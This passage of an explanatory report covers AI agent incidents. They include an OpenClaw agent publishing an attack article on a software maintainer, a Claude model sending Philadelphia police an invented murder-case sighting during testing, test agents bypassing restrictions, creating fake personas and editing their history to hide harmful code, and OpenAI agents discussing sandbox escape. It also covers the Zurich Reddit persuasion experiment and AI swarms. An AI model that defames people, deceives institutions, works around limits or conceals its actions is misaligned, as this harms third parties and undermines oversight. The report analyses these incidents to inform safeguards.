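GitHub's records are strong evidence against a human impostor. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in, according to Shambaugh's third post on The Shamblog. The records are much weaker evidence that nobody directed the attack, because the public record could look the same if the operator had sent the agent one short message in the eighth hour.

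Most of the evidence on that question comes from the operator, who is anonymous and had good reason to deny involvement. Outsiders have not seen the private messages between the operator and the agent. An hour or two after the story began to spread, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This suggests a possible profit motive, although Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were probably responsible. In the operator's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were a deliberate troll.

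Some readers of Shambaugh's posts still suspected that a human had directed the agent. One thought the article's tone was too different from the agent's other writing, and speculated that an operator had taken the rejection personally. Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their own websites. Another reader replied that an operator could get one by asking only for an emotional argument against discrimination. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a much higher figure.

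Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to victims whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack, since such attacks are now easy to produce either way. The difference does matter for prevention. A rule that a person must approve each post might have stopped the article if the agent acted alone, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

### Cheap to write, hard to answer

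A person with a grudge could have written the same article, but it would have taken an evening. The agent needed only a few commands to collect Shambaugh's history and publish the result. Shambaugh worries that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people this way.

Answering the article took much more effort. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting his first post, even though he was unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he did not fear that an angry stranger might come after him. He had also removed his personal details from the companies that sell such data. Someone without that background might have been frightened and not known how to respond.

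The article could also cause harm long after the quarrel ended. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin internet research institute, notes that search engines indexed the article and journalists picked it up. Shambaugh imagines a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application, and the chatbot reporting that he is prejudiced. He tried asking several chatbots about the case, but their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers suggested that the main cause was a piece of text that makes Claude refuse to continue, which people had posted all over the agent's GitHub pages. His test is therefore a poor guide to what an employer would see.

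### Invented quotations in Ars Technica

Another AI system distorted the story within days. On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with made-up quotations from Shambaugh. He guessed that a chatbot had invented them when it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI programs.

The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. He had asked an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post, but the tool refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase and mistook it for Shambaugh's words. He was ill and did not check the quotations against the original. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article on 15 February, and the site later fired him.

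The fake quotations did not repeat the agent's accusations. One was close to Shambaugh's real concerns, so it probably did his reputation little harm. No AI system is known to have repeated the accusations as fact, but one could. DuckDuckGo's search tool repeated a hoax about Trump's death that June. The Ars Technica case shows that an AI error about a private person can get past a professional newsroom.

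### Removal and correction

GitHub hosted the agent's website and could have removed the article, but Shambaugh asked it not to delete the agent's account so that the public would have a record. The article eventually came down, according to *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the security company Sysdig's forum, but a copy remained available. Removal stops people from finding the original, which may be enough for a victim few people have heard of. It can also destroy evidence the victim needs to identify the operator or bring a lawsuit.

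Corrections helped Shambaugh more. His own posts gave readers the missing context, and he wrote that they had worked "for now". But they worked partly because the story attracted worldwide attention, which most victims could not expect. A vague correction can also mislead. Some people took Ars Technica's retraction of its article to mean that the attack itself was in doubt, so Shambaugh asked the site to restore the article and state exactly what was wrong with it.

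### Finding the operator

The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so its developers could not turn the agent off centrally. The operator left it running for six days after the article appeared. It stopped its activity on GitHub only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for a shutdown.

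In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh explained how a victim might trace such a person. A court could order GitHub to reveal the email address behind the account, then order Google to reveal who owned that address, and so on. Each step takes time and money, and the search may still end with a false name.

US courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that someone suing for defamation must produce evidence supporting the claim before a court will unmask an anonymous critic. This protects people who criticise the powerful, but it means a victim with a weak case may never learn whom to sue. A scheme that linked agents to their owners could make it easier to find the person responsible.

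### What a defamation claim would require

In the United States, a person suing for defamation must prove four things, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. In a suit over the matplotlib article, only one of them would be easy to prove.

| Requirement | The case against the article |
|---|---|
| A false and defamatory statement of fact | Weak, since most of the insults are opinions about Shambaugh's motives |
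| Publication to someone else | Strong, since anyone could read it |
| Fault | Uncertain, since the operator denies having read it first |
| Damage | Probably limited, since Shambaugh's reply was effective |

In February, Shambaugh and several news reports called the article defamatory. By March he had told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the false parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He was probably right about the law, although it would be much easier to sue if an agent falsely accused someone of a crime.

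The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. A court might find it negligent to let an agent publish articles about named people without reading them first, but this remains untested.

### Who is the publisher?

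An agent is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it. HIIG distinguishes between responsibility for a particular statement and responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests the second kind of responsibility may be more suitable when no human decided what the agent would say.

*When AI Speaks for Itself*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, argues that those who design, deploy or control an agent may be liable for what it does. On that basis, the operator is the most obvious defendant in the matplotlib case, because they gave the agent a blog and told it not to ask before responding. The analysis cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. However, that case concerned negligent misrepresentation, and the airline was easy to identify.

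GitHub would probably not be liable, because under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act a website is not the publisher of information that someone else provides. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that Section 230 is unlikely to protect an AI company whose own program composes the text. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, take the same view. But a victim would first have to show which company's model wrote the article, which could be difficult when the operator used several. The company could also blame the operator's instructions.

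### Lawsuits against Google and OpenAI

Courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots and search summaries, where the company behind the text is known. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements generated by Google's AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. In July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the case to continue. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

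Starbuck had to show that other people had received the statements. Part of his evidence was alleged output from Google's AI stating that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google objected that he was relying on a source he had called untruthful. Adams accepted the claim for now because Delaware requires only that an allegation be possible at this stage, so Starbuck will need better evidence later. Publication would be much easier to prove for an article on an open website.

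Starbuck must also prove actual malice, since both sides treated him as a public figure, and must connect it to particular people at Google. His best evidence may be the two letters he sent Google in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the right employees read the letters and did nothing, that could help show they knew about the problem. The radio host Mark Walters lost a similar case against OpenAI in 2025, partly because he had no evidence that anyone there knew ChatGPT's statement about him was probably false. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

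A second case may test how much a warning to the company matters. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely said he was serving a life sentence and attributed the claim to Wikipedia. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new complaint in October, alleging that false claims continued into September 2026, long after he had told the company about them. He has not yet proved these allegations.

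As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. However, So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google is contesting the ruling.

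Warnings are harder to use against an anonymous operator, because the victim does not know where to send them. In the matplotlib case, the agent told its operator about the backlash, and the operator still left it running. That might help to show negligence, but it does not show that the operator knew the article contained false statements. A victim would have a stronger case after posting a specific correction where the agent would read it, if the agent's records showed that it had passed the correction on to the operator.

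## A false tip to police and other deceptions by agents under test

The article about Scott Shambaugh was public, so he could find it and reply. An agent can also send a false statement privately to an institution that can act on it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic sells to businesses, sent Philadelphia police a tip about a real murder case, reporting a sighting it had invented. Anthropic was testing the model at the time, and nobody had asked it to deceive the police.

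### How the tip reached the police

Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a report on its models' behaviour. The model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police department collects tips about open cases. The pages were real and the internet connection was live, so the agent could reach the site without any fault in the set-up.

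Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the rules of the test. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or submitting anything "destructive", but did not prohibit it from submitting a form.

The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the killer, and the agent left the contact details blank. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content for its task. This is plausible, since its job was to invent examples, but the police received a first-person statement that wasn't marked as an example.

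The tip entered the department's records, but the email about it went to a spam folder, where nobody noticed it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had been reviewing old test records since July, starting with cyber security tests and leaving the tests it thought less risky until last. It shut down the test the day it found the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October.

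The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable" and credited their own review procedures with limiting the damage. But no officer saw the tip until Anthropic reported it, so the spam filter did the most to limit the damage. It is unknown whether a person would have rejected the tip.

### The other actions in the report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Novaknown relays a New York Times report that the forms included 20 incomplete US visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. In a related test, the model was supposed to fill in forms and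 stop before the last step, but it submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete its task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this pattern well, because the agent had met no restriction and what it did was enough to complete the task. The forms it submitted by mistake also look more like errors than workarounds. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce such behaviour, but a model that has learned to stop at restrictions could still invent a witness if it thought it was writing an example.

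Anthropic judged that the incidents it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than earlier cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. That is a fair description of what happened, but a poor guide to how dangerous the behaviour is, because the outcome in Philadelphia depended on a filter that the company did not control.

The judgement also covers only the incidents that Anthropic has found, and incidents of this kind are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 481 million test transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found four break-ins, all already known, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic published this on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. A search for break-ins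 could easily miss an agent that filled in a form on a page it was allowed to visit.

### False identities in two other tests

The Philadelphia agent claimed to be a witness only once and gave no name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate deception in the cyber security test where agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get a public software project to accept harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fictitious people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

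The maintainer was not fooled and refused the code. The institute noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account a week later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

That rate of about one run in five does not apply to ordinary use. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. The institute is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

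The evidence of false identity is weaker in the second case, which involved OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 different names posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks. Some messages shared possible ways to impersonate the site's moderators, which shows that agents considered doing so, but not that any did or that anyone believed them. Many openly identified themselves as OpenAI agents.

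The clearest harm was to the wiki's human moderator, who spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI had not made the episode public. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered it in late August and took their findings to Reuters. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. But Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said the company had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked earlier about cases similar to its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

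### Why a false report to an institution is different

Anyone who sees a public falsehood can contradict it. The false report of a Pentagon explosion affected the market for only minutes, partly because so many people could look for other pictures or witnesses. But a false tip to the police may have only one reader, and the person it harms may never learn that it exists. That reader also has the power to question a suspect or apply for a search warrant.

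If the Philadelphia tip had passed the filter and an analyst had sent it to the detective on the case, the detective would have had nobody to call back and might have looked for camera footage or questioned residents again. This would have wasted some time, and it might have upset the victim's family if they heard that a witness had come forward.

The false tip would have been worse if the detective already had a suspect. The detective could have assumed that "someone matching the description" meant that suspect, and taken the tip as independent support for a mistaken theory. US law limits how police can act on such a tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous tip that someone was carrying a gun did not, on its own, justify stopping and searching him. But police can combine a tip with other evidence, and a false sighting might get a weak warrant application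 approved.

The tip could also have helped a guilty person. US prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused. If the sighting seemed to point to someone else, a defence lawyer could use it to raise doubt at trial, and the prosecution would have no witness to question.

A wrongful arrest was still unlikely, because several people would have had to trust a vague, anonymous message. Repeated tips are a more realistic danger. If an automated test sent 1,000 of them and each took 20 minutes to dismiss, the police would lose about 333 hours, more than eight weeks of one person's work, and genuine tips would have to wait in the same queue.

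People send false tips too, but the law gives them a reason not to. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence when you know you have none. The threat of prosecution does not deter an agent, and the law would be hard to apply to a company that did not know what its agent had written.

### Simulated websites and blocked forms

The surest way to protect outsiders is to test agents on copies of websites that have no connection to the real ones. If the Philadelphia agent had been tested this way, only the testers would have received its tip.

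Testers should block outside connections at the network level and check the block before each test, whatever they tell the model. In the four break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in September, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Such a mistake may be worse than a test in which the model is told that it is online, because a model that believes everything around it is fictional has less reason to be careful.

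A less restrictive option is to let an agent read live pages but stop it from submitting anything. Software outside the agent can do this by blocking most requests that send data to a website. This block would probably have stopped both the tip and the visa applications, without relying on the model to decide what counts as "destructive". It would need exceptions, since some websites handle harmless searches the same way as form submissions, and a few change their records when someone opens a link.

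An agent that notices the block may also look for a way around it, given the persistence Anthropic describes. Testers could avoid this by intercepting the submitted form and returning a fake version of the website's confirmation page. They would learn that the agent had tried to submit a false tip, and the police would never receive it. This works best for simple forms, because in a longer process the testers would have to fake every later page.

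### The case for testing on the live internet

Simulated websites contain only what their designers thought to include. For example, Claude submitted real forms by mistake because it acted as if a confirmation page would follow, and there was none. A designer who assumed the same might have added that page to the simulated site, and the test would have missed the problem. Customers already use agents on live websites, so a fault that testers miss may appear later, when nobody is checking for it.

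The AI Security Institute had further reasons to give its agents internet access. It wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, and real attackers have that access. The agents also needed it to download tools. A test without internet access could make a dangerous model look safe.

These are strong arguments for realism, but they don't justify exposing people who never agreed to take part. Letting agents read real pages but not send anything would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. Testers who need to study real submissions could recruit volunteer organisations and warn their staff. A police department might well agree to receive clearly marked test tips for a week. The tests would be less realistic because volunteers would be on their guard, but that seems acceptable.

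Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Finding the problem and telling those affected

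As with the Indian organisations in the CERT-In notice, the Philadelphia police learned what had happened only because the AI company told them. Anthropic said it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. A company has good reason to check its facts before it contacts the police about a murder case, but a short preliminary notice with the date and wording of the tip would have been enough for officers to find it. (A White House mandate on reporting security incidents, mentioned in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), might not cover a false tip.)

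But faster notice would have saved only nine of the 81 days. The other 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so monitoring during the test would have helped far more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. But it looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The Philadelphia agent was supposed to be online, so the classifier might not have reacted. A simpler rule that alerted staff whenever an agent submitted a form to a government website would have suited this case better.

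### Checks by the institution

Requiring every informant to give a name and a working telephone number would have blocked the tip, but it would also discourage witnesses who fear revenge, which is why many tip lines accept anonymous reports. A stricter spam filter might also block a frightened witness who wrote an equally vague message and left the same boxes empty.

Investigators often keep some details of a crime secret to test whether a witness knows about it. An agent that has read only the public page could only guess those details. But a genuine passer-by might not know them either, so the test is better for deciding how much weight to give a tip than whether to read it. The form could also ask for specifics, such as what the person was wearing, which officers could compare with camera footage. A capable agent could invent an answer, but an invented detail is easier to disprove than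 "someone matching the description".

The software maintainer in the AI Security Institute's test had an advantage over the police. The maintainer could inspect the code itself, so it did not matter how many people seemed to support it or who they claimed to be. Even so, the institute warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

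## Networks of automated accounts that try to change opinion

In the AI Security Institute's test, one agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into approving its code. Someone could do the same on a public forum, with far more accounts and thousands of readers. The best-known real-world evidence on how people respond to hidden AI accounts comes from an experiment that a University of Zurich team ran on the discussion site Reddit without telling the people involved.

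### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used 34 accounts to post arguments written by AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

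The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how its software replied to a post:

1. **Filtering.** A model rejected posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. **Assignment.** The software randomly chose one of three ways to write the reply. The "generic" version used only the post. The "personalised" version also used details about the poster. The "community" version used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.
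3. **Profiling.** For personalised replies, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. **Drafting and ranking.** The software wrote 16 replies, and a model picked a winner through a knockout tournament.
5. **Posting.** An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher also read every comment, so these accounts had more supervision than most AI agents, but the review did not stop the software from inventing personal histories. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the reviewer wants the deception to work. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work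 at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or experience.

The draft measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Source of the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
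| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Experienced users are a more informative comparison than the average user, because the human average includes many careless replies, while the software posted the best of 16 drafts. The generic AI replies had a higher success rate than about 96% of people who had already earned at least 30 deltas and commented regularly.

### What the experiment cannot show

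The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that later disappeared. If none of the people who wrote the missing posts had changed their minds, the AI success rates would be less than half those in the table. The draft does not specify whether the human rate excludes deleted posts or posts about recent events. All 1,783 comments together earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, which is still well above 3%, but this total includes comments that the team did not analyse.

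A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. People visit r/changemyview to hear opposing arguments, and they can award a delta for a good point without changing how they vote or what they believe a month later. The team did not follow up with them. Some forum members also questioned whether all the posters were human.

The experiment also cannot show why the comments worked. The team did not randomly assign invented identities, so the effect of those identities is unknown. The community-style replies came from one specially trained model and the others from a mixture of three models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the style from that of the model.

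The experiment tested how well individual accounts could persuade people. The 1,532 comments in the released archive were spread across 1,515 discussions, so a poster almost always saw only one of these comments, and the accounts did not create a false majority. The results therefore don't show what a coordinated group could do.

### Why the study was condemned

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told their members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI, and that the team had switched from the arguments its ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

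The committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team did not follow this advice, which was not binding. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

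The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university at first defended publication, saying the findings were valuable and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

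The researchers' defence is weakest on the invented identities, because they could have tested arguments without disclosing that AI wrote them and still barred the software from claiming to be a rape survivor. OpenAI had already tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving its members, although that method could not show how people respond in a live discussion.

The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The team then decided not to publish. Because the draft has not had the scrutiny that normally comes with publication, its results deserve less confidence than those of a published experiment.

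### From hidden accounts to swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards common goals and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. A swarm could give each account its own style and history, so that many accounts under one operator would look like unconnected people who happened to agree.

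Researchers have observed parts of this, but the complete operation is still a forecast.

| Step | What has happened | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep identities | The Zurich team ran accounts over four months | Thousands of characters that remember earlier conversations and stay in a community for years |
| Coordinate | Four accounts flooded Moltbook, a network for AI agents | Accounts that divide up the work of persuading people |
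| Test messages | The Zurich software ranked drafts before posting | Millions of small experiments on live readers |
| Adapt | Chatbots adjust their arguments within a conversation | A whole network that changes tactics as the public responds |
| Create false agreement | Simple automated accounts repeat messages to look like a crowd | A varied, convincing crowd that changes public opinion |

The Moltbook case shows why such accounts could be hard to detect. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the total, often posting right after one another. Software that looks for copied text would have missed them, because each account's comments were more varied than a typical user's. The pattern fits a coordinated bot farm using varied prompts better than one person writing by hand, but it does not show that the AI agents planned anything together.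 Moltbook is also meant for AI agents, so the case is not evidence that such a network can persuade people.

Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass critics, much as a single agent did when it attacked a software maintainer, and plant false claims in the text used to train future AI models. They cite the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them. The network's existence does not show how much it has changed what AI models say.

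### How persuasive AI conversations are

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested open conversation with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

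A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok 3 and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably came from later training. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

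Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, which is consistent with the tiny difference between the generic and personalised replies in Zurich. Argyle (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring a message but, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversation was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their sample was larger, but the disagreement suggests that the benefit of conversation depends on the setting.

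The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But the extra claims were often wrong:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

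Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. The conversations they tested moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and 16% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. This is slightly reassuring, because a company could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. It also means that a persuasive model can spread false beliefs even if its operator only wants to win an argument.

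The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model privately, where an AI company's safeguards wouldn't apply.

All these models are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

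### The case for doubting the threat

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that AI accounts will change many votes. The internet already contains more false claims than anyone could read. A political group that wants to mislead people can do so without AI by reusing old photographs, presenting real events out of context or paying people to write posts. Making posts cheaper to write does not help the group much if its main difficulty is getting people to read them.

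Attention is scarce outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and acknowledge that few people may choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters, 1% of them complete a conversation, and one in 50 of those then changes their vote. The campaign gains 200 votes. That could decide a very close local race but rarely a national one, and the opposing campaign could also use AI.

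Studies of real campaigns have also found small effects. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's Twitter operation during the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

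This evidence should be treated with caution because the 2016 operation depended on human staff, who could not hold millions of individual conversations. The operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, which a study of votes would miss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports are evidence that AI is used this way, but not that it has changed any election result in 2026. To measure that, researchers would need to know which voters had seen the messages and compare them with similar voters who had not.

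### What the experts surveyed in 2025 thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information by 2030 at 12.8% if AI companies and governments took no further action. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global breakdown of truth and trust.

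That figure is for false information that AI spreads by accident, so it does not estimate the danger from swarms. The survey put deliberate campaigns in a separate category, "disinformation and influence", which 22.1% of the experts named among their three greatest concerns. The survey also records opinions, and the experts had little data for estimating the probability of something this rare.

In written comments, one expert argued that misinformation was already a weapon in elections and was eroding trust. Another, commenting on toxic content, expected that coordinated campaigns could do severe local damage during elections or conflicts where institutions were weak, but thought a catastrophe from such content alone unlikely within five years. The second view fits the evidence on persuasion better, because small average effects across a country are compatible with serious harm in one town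 or small community.

### Why false agreement could still mislead

Schroeder and colleagues argue, in reply to the sceptics, that a swarm can change opinion even if no single message is very persuasive. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is often sensible because several people who formed their opinions separately provide more evidence than one. A swarm exploits this by making one operator's opinion look like the separate opinions of many people.

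A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and regards each supporter as weak evidence, enough to raise a 50% belief to 55%. If the reader treats ten supporters as independent, the odds that the claim is true become:

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 to 1

If an undecided reader sees ten comments supporting a claim, each of which would alone raise their belief from 50% to 55%, treating the comments as independent raises it to about 88%. But if one operator runs all ten accounts, the reader has heard only one opinion and should believe the claim no more than 55%.

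Real readers do not follow this formula, and they may discount strangers who all say the same thing. The automated accounts also have to reach them, so the sceptics' point about attention still applies. Ten accounts might dominate a discussion of a local planning decision, but few people would notice them among 10,000 comments on a presidential debate. Small forums and specialist communities therefore seem more exposed than national elections.

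Neither the Zurich team nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an apparent crowd changes people's beliefs, since their participants usually met one AI at a time. A better experiment would show volunteers the same arguments from different numbers of AI accounts and check whether their beliefs changed with the number of accounts.

A claim can also cause harm without persuading people for long. For example, the false news reports that moved share prices did so within minutes. Exposing a network of automated accounts can also do harm, because people may start to dismiss real opponents as bots.

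### Detecting coordinated accounts

Websites can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, for example by posting at the same times or sharing the same links. Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. The other 13 were still active when the moderators announced the experiment. According to the draft, no user suspected that AI had written the comments. Reddit later improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

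A swarm could avoid these checks by varying its accounts' writing and timing. Stricter checks would catch more real people, because genuine campaigners also post in bursts and share the same links. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 accounts are automated. A detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of human accounts would flag 900 automated accounts and 1,980 human ones. Losing an account this way is especially hard on anonymous users, who may have to reveal who they are to get it back.

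Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring with public audits, partly because websites have a reason to tolerate automated accounts, which make a site look busier and can raise its advertising revenue. They also suggest withholding advertising revenue from posts by malicious swarms. This would not harm anonymous speakers. It would discourage operators who want money, but it would not deter a government.

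### Proof of personhood

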